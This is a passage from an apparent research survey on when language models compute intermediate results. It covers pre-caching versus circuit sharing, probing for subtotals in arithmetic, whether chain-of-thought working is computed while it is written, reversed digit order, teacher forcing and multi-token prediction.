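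Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without myopic training. The gap in loss between the two versions increased with size from 70 million parameters upwards. All these models had already had ordinary pretraining, so the myopic versions started with states that losses at later positions had helped to shape. The gap could be different for models trained myopically from the beginning. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a similar trend in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures and cautions against treating the experiments as strong evidence.

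### Separating pre-caching from circuit sharing

Rofin and colleagues used two small tasks to test pre-caching and circuit sharing separately. Each sequence starts with ten symbols drawn at random from A, B and C, and the next ten symbols depend on those. In Majority, the network must output the most common symbol. In Conditioned Majority, it must output the symbol that most often came right after an A. For the sequence A B C A B C C A C B, the answer is C in Majority and B in Conditioned Majority.

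They blocked pre-caching with myopic training. To block circuit sharing, they used one set of weights for the first ten tokens and another for the rest, so features learned in the second half couldn't appear in the first half through shared weights. The table shows accuracy on the first symbol of the answer.

| What the researchers blocked | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.99 |
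| Circuit sharing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pre-caching | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Majority doesn't need pre-caching because a single attention step can count the symbols when the answer is due. Conditioned Majority takes two steps because the network first has to mark each symbol that follows an A, and later count the marked symbols. The marks don't help predict the next random symbol, so myopic training doesn't reward the network for making them.

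The Majority networks also tracked the most common symbol during the first ten tokens, where it did not help predict the next token. Most of the training signal for this tracking came from the shared part of the gradient. The networks learned to count because they needed the result at the end, and the same weights then also counted at earlier tokens.

The results for Conditioned Majority were less clear. When each half had its own weights, pre-caching produced the marks. In ordinary networks, no part of the gradient clearly dominated, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that those networks learned a less reliable shortcut.

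### Board squares that don't affect the next move

The board game Othello is a richer example. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and the positions of the discs determine which moves are legal. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. Some squares are irrelevant to that prediction because flipping the disc on them wouldn't change which moves are legal, but they may still matter several moves later.

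To find out why the network represents such squares, the researchers measured how much each part of the gradient contributed. They first trained the network and found the direction $w$ in its states that represents a square. Then they repeated the training with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. At each step, they calculated how much each part of the gradient reduced the mismatch with the final network,

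$$R = \tfrac12\left(\langle w, r_{\theta}\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2,$$

where $r_\theta$ is the current state and $r_{\theta^*}$ is the final one. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals over training. Positive numbers mean that this part of the gradient helped to build the feature.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
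|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part made no clear contribution to learning squares that didn't affect the next move. The network still learned them through the other two parts, and circuit sharing seems to have contributed more than pre-caching. Probes were less accurate on these squares than on the relevant ones, which fits their weaker training signal. This also helps explain why other researchers found that such networks represent the board imperfectly. The measurements cover 16 central squares in one network and varied a lot between stages of the game.

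### Stories and computer code

Rofin and colleagues also trained small four-layer language models on simple children's stories. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Grammar hardly depended on pre-caching. Probes identified parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both kinds of model, and the direct part of the gradient contributed more to these features than the pre-cached part. The exception was a token's position in the original story, to which pre-caching contributed more than direct learning in the middle layers.

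The gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap Wu and colleagues measured in GPT-2, although the story models are far smaller. This doesn't contradict their finding that the gap grows with size, because the experiments aren't directly comparable. They used different texts and training lengths, and seem to have blocked gradients in slightly different places. Wu and colleagues let a later loss train the weights that attention uses to read earlier states, whereas Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after that step. The accuracy gaps in multiplication and the loss gaps in text are also on different scales.

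Retraining a large model twice would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues studied the finished Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They split its states in one layer into about 16,000 features, switched off one feature at a time at a single token, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$, the ratio of later to immediate effects is

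$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}.$$

A feature for the article "An" had a ratio of 0.011, so nearly all its effect was on the next token. The highest ratio, about 13,700, was for a feature for class and method definitions in computer code. Features with very high or very low ratios tended to concern code, maths or the formal structure of text. Rofin and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the logarithm of the ratio for each group and found a spread of 1.63 for these formal features and 1.23 for the others. Under those curves, about 3.3 percent of formal features would have a ratio more than 20 times their group's typical value, compared with 0.7 percent of the others.

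Training on code plausibly rewards preparation because a definition can determine what is allowed many lines later. But the ratio is weaker evidence about training than the Othello measurements, because it describes what a feature does in the finished model and only approximates the balance between the pre-cached and direct parts near the end of training. A very high ratio can also result from an immediate effect close to zero. Language models wrote the feature descriptions and classified features as formal or not.

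### Why look-ahead can come from breadcrumbs

Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead using Gemma 2's current state, then checked which features the map relied on. The map tended to rely less on features with a high ratio of later to immediate effects, at every distance tested, even though we might expect features with large later effects to be the ones that reveal future tokens.

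The features that best predict later tokens tend to also help predict the next token, which is the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In a text about cooking, for instance, the topic makes some words more likely both now and five words later. A probe can then predict later words even if the model has computed nothing specifically for them.

Pre-caching is compatible with this finding because a stored result needn't predict any particular token. At the 4 in "3+4+5=12", a stored 7 would be useful later, but it can't reveal the answer before the model has seen the 5. Someone who looked only for predictions of future tokens would miss it. Conversely, being able to predict a future token from a model's state doesn't show that training rewarded the model for preparing it. The finding is a correlation across many features, so individual features could still both predict later tokens and come from pre-caching.

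### When is the reward weak?

Next-token training rewards a model for computing A+B early if doing so lowers the loss on a later token. At the equals sign, attention can collect A, B and C together, as it collects all ten symbols in Majority. If the remaining layers can then add the three numbers, computing A+B earlier brings little benefit. Computing an intermediate result early helps more when the calculation has more steps than the remaining layers can carry out, as in Conditioned Majority and long multiplication.

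A model can sometimes produce a later token without relying on information prepared for it, as rhyming couplets show. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme for the second. Ma and Rui found that probes could read this rhyme from the internal state at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

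Storing a result that is rarely needed also lowers the average loss very little. Suppose that storing a subtotal raises the probability of the right answer from 80 to 90 percent, which lowers the loss at that token by about 0.12. If one token in 100,000 is such an answer, the average loss falls by about 0.000001. With limited capacity, the model may reduce the loss more by using the same weights for something more common. In the sine task, by contrast, the network had nothing else difficult to learn, so even a rarely used result was worth storing.

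A task's demands can matter more than whether the training target is the next token. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens. Models trained to find paths carried much more information about later steps, whether they were trained to predict one token at a time or several.

When the next token depends on a later word, even the direct part of the gradient rewards working that word out early. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied such cases in Qwen-3 models. For example, if there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, a model must work out that 1 remains before it can choose between "is" and "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". In a similar test, the two smallest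 models always chose "a", even before "accountant", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" where it was needed. Intervening on features for the coming word changed the choice of article.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest two reasons why such planning develops late. One is that it is hard to learn, because a model has to identify the coming word and also work out what should come before it, and the second step differs from task to task. The other is that the training text always supplies the correct earlier tokens. A model that would have written "a" still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so failing to plan raises its loss only on the article.

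## When does a language model compute an intermediate sum?

In a short sum such as "A+B+C=", language models seem not to add anything until they reach the equals sign. A model could compute A+B as soon as it has read B, but the subtotal has no immediate use, and training only weakly rewards computing it early for later use (pre-caching) if the model can add all three numbers at the end.

### Waiting for the equals sign

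To test whether Llama-3-8B needs an early subtotal, *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) restricted the model in two ways to make one impossible. The problems used numbers from 0 to 100, each a single token, and the model had to answer immediately, without written working.

One restriction makes the tokens wait. For the 4 in "3+4+5=", the researchers ran the model on many sums with a 4 in the middle and random numbers on either side. They averaged the state at the 4 after a certain number of layers and put the average in place of the real state:

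$$\tilde h_t = \mathbb{E}\left[h_t(x') \mid x'_t = x_t\right].$$

Here $h_t(x')$ is the state at token $t$ in a random sum $x'$ with the same token in that position. If the middle number of a three-number sum is 4, the average still represents the 4, but it contains no information about the preceding 3, so it can't contain the subtotal 7.

The other restriction limits attention in the layers that follow. Every token except the last can attend only to itself and the marker that opens the text. The last token, which in this format is a space after the equals sign, can attend to all the others for a few layers, after which the same limit applies to it.

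Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0. It kept its accuracy when the tokens waited for 15 layers and lost it when they waited for 16. Two layers were then enough for the last token to collect the numbers:

| Layers | Earlier tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | Know nothing about the other numbers | Knows nothing about the numbers |
| 15 and 16 | Read only themselves | Reads all the numbers |
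| 17 to 31 | Read only themselves | Reads only itself and computes the answer |

Under these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5 percent of the A+B+C sums it normally gets right. Mamidanna and colleagues call what remains the all-for-one subgraph. In it, the token for B receives no information about A, so the model doesn't need to compute A+B at that token.

The unrestricted model seems to work in much the same way. Cutting the last token off from the numbers in layer 15 alone sharply reduced accuracy on every task. The logit lens, which converts a state partway through the model into scores for possible next tokens, showed the right answer emerging around layer 24 with or without the restrictions. In the restricted model, five of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 were enough for 95.5 percent accuracy, and three of those mainly read the first, second and third number respectively.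 *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for sums of two numbers, in which attention in layers 12 to 19 brings the numbers to the last token and later MLPs produce the result.

The early layers still matter, though. When Mamidanna and colleagues skipped them by inserting each token's original embedding, the model got every answer wrong. The model apparently needs to process each number separately before it can combine them.

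The results were weaker for other tasks and models:

| Task | Model | Accuracy without restrictions | Share of right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A−B+C | Llama-3-8B | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A−B+C | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A+B | Llama-3-8B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A+B | Pythia-6.9B | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| A+B | GPT-J | 55.9% | 64.7% |
| A+B as a story about cookies | Llama-3-8B | 99.8% | 0.5% |
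| A+B in Python code | Llama-3-8B | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Pythia and GPT-J were too inaccurate on three-number sums to be tested on them. In the settings chosen for these models, the last token began collecting two numbers after nine layers and took another seven or eight to finish.

Llama's failure on stories and code matters more, because most arithmetic in ordinary text looks more like a story than "A+B+C=". The prompt "The sum of A and B is" worked perfectly, so the wording alone doesn't explain the failure. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs more components to understand a story or a program. It might also pass numbers between tokens earlier in such texts, or need more layers to collect them. So the evidence for waiting is strong only for bare sums and very direct descriptions of them.

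### Does next-token training cause the waiting?

Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that language models have no spare "bandwidth" for intermediate results because they are trained to predict the next token at every position. They propose giving more weight to important tokens during training, but they didn't train any models to test the idea.

A loss at every token can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues' networks had one too and still learned to compute sines that weren't needed for any immediate prediction. Those networks had no other good way to get the answer, whereas Llama has 15 layers left after its last token has collected A, B and C.

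Waiting for the whole expression also avoids wasted work. If "3+4" is followed by "×5", the subtotal 7 is useless because the multiplication comes first.

Testing longer sums would help distinguish these explanations. If the model delays adding because its last layers are enough to do the sum, it should start adding earlier when there are too many numbers for those layers to handle. If the dense signal prevents early subtotals, the model should still add late and get long sums wrong.

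### Early in layers or early in tokens?

Mamidanna and colleagues say their result contradicts studies in which models work out one step before the next. Part of the conflict disappears because "before" can mean earlier in the text or in an earlier layer. A model could compute A+B at the token for B, which is early in the text. It could also compute A+B at the equals sign in layer 18, say, and add C in layer 20, so that the subtotal comes late in the text but in an earlier layer than the final sum.

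The all-for-one experiment shows that the model doesn't need a subtotal at B. It doesn't show what happens within the last token's remaining layers, where the researchers looked only for the final answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intermediate sum for month questions appears within the last token, at layer 18, before the model names a month.

A model may not need a subtotal to compute A+B+C, because it can add three numbers in one step. An expression such as (4+5)*3 is a better test of whether it computes one, because the model has to find 9 first unless it multiplies 4 and 5 by 3 separately.

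Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards the wrong answer, 9. But in combination with features that indicate further steps, they also activated circuits that use 9 as an input to the multiplication, which leads to the right answer. The researchers call this trace suggestive of how models reuse their circuits, but it is a single example.

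Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, looked for intermediate values in many expressions, such as the 9 needed to get 11 from "2+3*3=". Llama 3.2-3B solved 4,401 of their 8,547 problems. In 63.6 percent of those, the logit lens ranked the intermediate value first somewhere in layers 16 to 27, and the value always reached first place after an MLP, not after attention. They apparently applied the lens at the end of the prompt, in which case the value was early only in layer order, not in token position.

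They also exchanged some coordinates between the states of the plus and times signs. In "2+3*3=", this could make the model rank 15, the result of adding first, above the correct answer, 11. The order of the steps therefore depends partly on what the model stores at the operators.

It is less clear whether the model used the intermediate values, because the researchers didn't replace 9 with another number to see if the answer changed. In a problem such as 2+3*1, the intermediate value is also one of the numbers in the prompt, so the model could rank it first without multiplying. One of their probes predicted which operation comes first with 100 percent accuracy, but it may have relied on the operators' positions. In their example pair, (2+3)*4 and (2*3)+4, the operator written first is also the one to calculate first.

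### An intermediate value that does arrive early

Factual recall is a clearer case of early computation. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first infer Texas and then recall Austin. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the two-step one.

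*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) found where in the text such a step takes place. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of a given city's country. At the city's last token, Shalev Merin replaced the part of the model's state that represents the country with the part representing another country. The answer changed to the other country's capital in 79 percent of pairs. The same replacement at the end of the prompt changed nothing in the layers tested, although the country was easy to read from the state there. The model had computed the country at the city's name and used it from there.

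The same may not be true of sums, because a city's name is enough to determine its country, whereas A+B depends on two numbers in different places. Knowing the country also helps to predict many of the words that tend to follow a city's name, so training on ordinary text rewards the model for working out the country immediately.

Two-step recall also depends on how the model learned the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B, on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned before fine-tuning.

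### Before the written working begins

Models can usually write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. They could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write steps that merely lead up to it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". They gave the model three worked examples of how to write out each step.

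The researchers trained a separate probe for every token, layer and variable, and counted a value as present if a probe predicted it with more than 90 percent accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes could predict B from the question with at most 50.5 percent accuracy and A with at most 17.9 percent. Once the model was writing its steps, both figures rose to about 100 percent. The other eight models showed the same pattern. It also held when the question ordered the equations so that the model could have solved each one as it read it, as in "A=2+3, B=1+A".

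Patching, which replaces a model's internal states with those from another problem, supported this. Patching the written steps often changed the final answer, but patching the question had little effect. When the model needed B for the last step, it relied on the 5 it had just written in "B=5" rather than on the equation B=2+3. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute their answers while writing.

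The worked examples may have encouraged this delay by showing the model restating and solving every equation, so it did not need to start sooner. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, it still got 77.8 percent of the problems right. No probe reached the 90 percent threshold for either value, but probes might never reach that threshold on a model that gets 22 percent of the problems wrong. These results therefore don't show whether the model computes B when answering directly, or where.

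### Why a probe can mislead

A probe accuracy of 50 percent might mean that the model has half-computed B, but it might also mean that the probe did the adding. Suppose a state contains the digits $d_1$ and $d_2$ separately, and the model hasn't combined them. A linear probe can give each possible sum $s$ the score

$$s\,(d_1+d_2) - \tfrac12 s^2 .$$

This score is a weighted sum of the two digits plus a constant, the only kind of function a linear probe can compute, and it is highest when $s = d_1+d_2$. For 2 and 3, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, so the probe correctly answers 5. Kudo and colleagues mixed additions with subtractions, so this method could not be perfectly accurate on their data, but a probe could still perform well above chance using only the separate digits.

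A linear probe can also partly predict a product that the model hasn't computed. If two digits are drawn evenly from 1 to 9, a weighted sum of them explains 88 percent of the variation in their product. This could be why Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues found that probes could read intermediate values almost from the first layer, long before the logit lens showed them.

A probe can also fail to find a digit that is present in the model's state. Shalev Merin made sets of ten word problems that were identical except for one digit, then subtracted the average of the ten states at the end of the prompt, which left only the differences caused by that digit. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit in Qwen2.5-7B with 85 percent accuracy on average. An ordinary probe, which sees one problem at a time, reached at most 27 percent, and even with 45,000 training questions the best result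 was 52 percent. In another model, a colour word unrelated to the problem also left a readable trace in the same place.

Shalev Merin therefore applies three main tests before accepting that a model has computed and used a value:

1. The probe has to do better than one that receives only the input digits. Otherwise the state may hold nothing but copies.
2. The value has to follow the operation. In matched problems that differ only in whether they call for a+b or a−b, the state should favour the sum in one and the difference in the other. Artificial states with the inputs mixed at random set the bar for passing.
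3. Replacing the value has to change the output. The replacement leaves out the part of the state that represents copied digits, since those could change the answer by themselves.

The replacement test works when the model's state certainly contains the value. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote B in a short format, replacing B's part of the state with that from another problem made the model write the other problem's B in 61 percent of pairs. Random replacements never did this. The test of the operation was less specific, because in small transformers it also gave positive results where the model held the value but didn't use it.

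### Does the subtotal travel to the answer?

When Shalev Merin repeated the experiment of Kudo and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary probe predicted the subtotal B with 64 percent accuracy from the model's state before the written steps. But the state didn't clearly reflect the operation. In a shorter format, replacing the whole state at the end of B's equation changed the B that the model later wrote in 96 percent of pairs. Replacing only the copy of the equation's last digit in that state changed it equally often, while replacing B but leaving the copied digit changed it in 2 percent. The apparent early subtotal was therefore mostly the copied digit.

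For direct answers, a simpler test avoids having to find B's part of the state. Take two problems with the same answer:

- A=1+B, B=3+2, so B is 5 and A is 6.
- A=2+B, B=2+2, so B is 4 and A is 6.

If the model stores B in the tokens after B's equation, copying the states of those tokens from the second problem to the first should combine 1 with 4 and give 5, which is wrong for both problems. Shalev Merin copied the states of all five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer at once, in every layer, and got the predicted answer in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs. Copying the state of the digit that differed, such as the 3 or the 2 at the start of B's equation, produced the predicted answer in 88 to 90 percent.

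So the model doesn't carry B forward by itself. The digits' tokens kept affecting the answer until layer 23 of 28, which suggests the model fetches the digits late and combines them at the end. This agrees with the all-for-one result, but in a model that Mamidanna and colleagues couldn't study because it splits numbers into digits.

A second version of the test checked for a finished answer instead of a subtotal. In pairs with different answers, copying the five tokens gave the other problem's answer in about 8 percent of cases, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. The model may therefore start to form its answer slightly early. The experiment covers only one model and one type of single-digit problem. A model that had memorised the answer to every combination of three digits would also retrieve the answer late.

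Shalev Merin also looked for the subtotal a+b in word problems that require a+b−c, using Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its state through the same layers up to four times. Shalev Merin found no clear sign of a+b at the end of the sentence that gives b, and replacing the whole state there didn't change the answer. Signs of a+b did appear just before the last digit of the answer, but they are ambiguous at that point because a+b also equals the answer plus c, so a state that contains the answer and c can look as if it contains the subtotal.

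*Beyond the Readout* (2026) similarly found that probes could read the result of a calculation at earlier tokens, but interventions controlled the model's answer best at the last token of the prompt.

### Leading models without written working

Stronger models can chain more steps internally. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the leading models at the end of 2025, on questions they had to answer immediately. Some questions asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. Harder ones asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, so the sum was an intermediate result.

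| Question | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two recalled numbers | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Element with that atomic number | 36.0% | 7.3% |

Both models usually found the sum when it was the answer, but they often failed when they had to use it in another step. Part of the drop in accuracy could come from failures to recall the element. When the prompt contained tables of all the necessary facts and repeated them with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 chained two or three lookups perfectly and four with more than 75 percent accuracy.

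Filler tokens also helped here. Adding a count from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 percent on questions with two steps of recall, and from 18 to 34 percent on those with three. With four steps, every model was at or near chance. The improvement fits the idea that models do much of this work after they have read the whole question. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. Any response with visible reasoning counted as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

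Writing out the working helps much more with ordinary maths problems than with general knowledge. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Qwen-7B solved 23.1 percent of grade-school word problems without written working and 91.1 percent with it. On a test of general knowledge, its score rose only from 74.1 to 78.7 percent. When a model writes "3+4=7" on the way to 3+4+5, the subtotal is a token it has to predict, so it no longer has to compute the subtotal before it is needed.

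## Do other training targets and answer formats change what is learned?

Changing the order of the digits, the training target or the written steps can let a network solve an arithmetic task it would otherwise fail. Training similar networks with different targets or formats and comparing them tests causes more directly than studying finished models. Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that language models add late because they are trained to make a prediction at every token, but they studied only models trained that way. Changing the target or format might alter which calculation a network learns, the tokens at which it calculates, or only how often it is right.

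### Writing the answer backwards

People write the digits of a sum from left to right, although carries move the other way. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry from the ones changes the first digit of the answer from 3 to 4.

Such cases are uncommon. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 8 or less and never produce a carry, and 45 add up to 10 or more and always do. Only for the 10 pairs that add up to 9 does the carry depend on the next column to the right. A model that looks one column ahead and guesses in those cases would get the carry right 95 percent of the time.

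A model that writes the ones digit first doesn't need to look ahead. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers up to 999. With answers in the usual order, accuracy stalled just above 85 percent, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, such as 128+367=594, accuracy jumped at around 2,500 examples and reached nearly 100 percent.

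Lee and colleagues explain the difference by what each digit depends on. The leading digit of a sum can depend on every digit of both numbers. If the answer is written in reverse, the network needs to learn only the school method's 200 cases, each consisting of two digits and an incoming carry. The carry doesn't appear in the text, but the network can recover it from the digits already there. In 36 + 59, the answer's ones digit is 5, which is less than 6, so the ones column must have produced a carry.

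Reversing the answer therefore spreads the calculation over several tokens, so a simpler rule is enough for each one. Tests by Lee and colleagues suggest that the network learned only part of that rule, though they didn't look inside it to check. When they left 500 numbers out of training, the network still added those numbers perfectly, which it couldn't have done by memorizing whole sums. But when they left out the digit 5 only in the ones column, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66 percent. A network that used one digit table for all columns could have learned about 5 from the tens and hundreds. The networks also did badly on numbers of a length they hadn't seen in training.

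*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) adds another reason for doubt. Small transformers that learned to add four numbers didn't master the answer's digits in the order people calculate them, whether or not the digits were reversed.

Reversed answers also help only a model that has learned to write them. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) asked Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, to write its answers backwards. It got 57 percent right, compared with 86 percent on a different set of sums answered in the usual order.

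### Looking one column ahead

Larger models that write one digit at a time seem to rely mostly on the next column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on three-digit sums with different carry patterns. The table shows how often each model got the first digit of the answer right.

| Carries in the sum | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
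| None | 100% | 100% |
| From the ones, stopping at the tens | 100% | 99% |
| From the tens | 100% | 99% |
| None, but the tens digits add up to 9 | 71% | 86% |
| From the ones, through tens digits that add up to 9 | 77% | 81% |

Almost all the errors came from sums where one column isn't enough to determine the answer. The near-perfect scores in the second row also suggest that these errors didn't come from a rough estimate. That row should include sums whose tens digits add up to 8 and reach 9 only with the carry, and a slightly wrong estimate would cause mistakes on those sums.

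Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models look exactly one digit ahead and guess when that isn't enough. They calculate that this method would get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, which is close to the models' actual scores. But they treat the 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely, and with random digits the method would be right only 95 percent of the time. On the hard cases, where the method would have to guess and would be right half the time, the models were right 71 to 86 percent of the time. If one sum in ten is a hard case, those rates imply overall scores of about 97 percent for Mistral and 98 percent for Gemma, which match their scores with one solved example in the prompt. So the models seem to have some information about the second column ahead.

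Probes found little sign that the models had computed the answer's ones digit before writing the hundreds digit. At that point, the probes could read the ones digit with less than 24 percent accuracy. However, a model can predict the carry without computing that digit, as long as it detects whether the ones column adds up to ten or more.

Looking one column ahead works less well with more numbers. When a model adds four numbers, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to 3, so it can change the carry that column passes on whenever the column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9. This happens in 30 percent of cases for random digits. Without a solved example, Mistral got only 42 percent of four-number sums completely right, and Gemma 38 percent. Carries can't explain all of these errors, because no carry reaches the ones column, and the models still got that digit wrong in 36 and 42 percent of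 sums.

Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits as one token, so it has to work out all three at once. It got all the hard three-digit cases right. On six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens, its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry started two columns beyond the token it was writing. So longer tokens seem to move the difficulty to the boundary between tokens rather than remove it.

### Shortcuts from the correct answer

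Next-token training always gives the network the correct earlier tokens of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) show in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can stop a network from learning the hardest step.

Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead from a starting point and one ends at a goal. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and gives the start and the goal. The network must write out the path between them. Once it has read the correct first step, it can look up each later step in the list, because only one connection leads onwards. Only the first step requires knowing which path reaches the goal.

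The networks learned the lookup but guessed the first step. With five paths to choose from, they guessed correctly about 20 percent of the time, even after training on 200,000 graphs. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

The first step is hard to learn alone because the network gets no credit for a partly correct method. To find it, the network can trace the path backwards from the goal. If this takes five operations and there are ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and getting even one operation wrong makes the prediction no better than chance. The network could have learned these operations one by one from the later steps, but it already predicts those steps with the lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning from the first step alone can take exponentially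 long, under assumptions that include this all-or-nothing credit.

Even small networks learned the task when they were trained to write the path backwards from the goal. Replacing the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless symbol also removes the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks couldn't fit even the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that replacing the tokens didn't work consistently.

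Addition has a milder form of the problem. Given the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model can predict the next digit without using the ones column. The 4 is one more than 1 + 2, so the tens column must have produced a carry. Since 4 + 5 is only 9, that column must also have received a carry, which makes its digit 0. Training on this digit therefore doesn't teach the model to follow a carry across two columns. Unlike in the graph task, partial methods do help in addition. Looking one column ahead gives the right first digit for most sums, which may be why Lee and colleagues' networks stalled at 85 percent instead of at chance.

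### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction trains a network to predict later tokens as well as the next one. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, give the network $k$ separate outputs, one for each of the next $k$ tokens, and minimise their average loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

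With $k=1$, this is ordinary next-token prediction. When the trained network answers a question, it uses only the next-token output, so any improvement must come from what the shared layers have learned.

On star graphs with two paths of five nodes, models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50 percent accuracy however much data they had. Training them to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100 percent with 500,000 examples.

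Huang and colleagues prove why this happens for a simplified two-layer transformer and a graph with two short paths, each with one middle node between the start and the end. The network must predict the middle node on the path to the goal. Its extra output predicts the token after that, which is the goal itself and already appears in the prompt. This output reads the first layer directly and trains it to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node that leads to the goal, so the network traces the path backwards. Under ordinary training, the first layer gets no separate signal and helps only if the second layer already uses its output. An eight-layer transformer trained on larger star graphs showed similar attention patterns.

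Multi-token prediction also did better in most tests on a branching tree, where every step requires a choice and the lookup shortcut doesn't work. So it does more than remove the shortcut. On star graphs, it changes the learned algorithm from guessing to tracing backwards.

The proof has little bearing on arithmetic because it requires the goal to be in the prompt, and the answer to a sum isn't. The experiment closest to arithmetic used Countdown, a puzzle in which the network combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent with seven predicted tokens. On logic puzzles in which the network must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 to 87.5 percent.

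In principle, though, predicting further ahead could reward a model for computing A+B early. In "3+4+5=12", with each number as one token, the answer comes four tokens after the 4. If the three numbers are random digits and an extra output at the 4 has to predict the answer, a network that uses only the 4 can't get its average loss below about 2.79. If it has computed the subtotal 7, ten answers are equally likely, from 7 to 16, and the loss can fall to 2.30. Ordinary training gives no such reward for computing the subtotal at that token. Training networks on these sums with and without the extra outputs would test whether the outputs move the addition to an earlier token.

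### Multiplication with disappearing steps

Reversing the answer isn't always enough. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, with every number written ones digit first. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. The running sum $\hat c_k$, the answer digit $c_k$ and the carry $r_k$ are then

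$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor .$$

For 12 × 34, the ones column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

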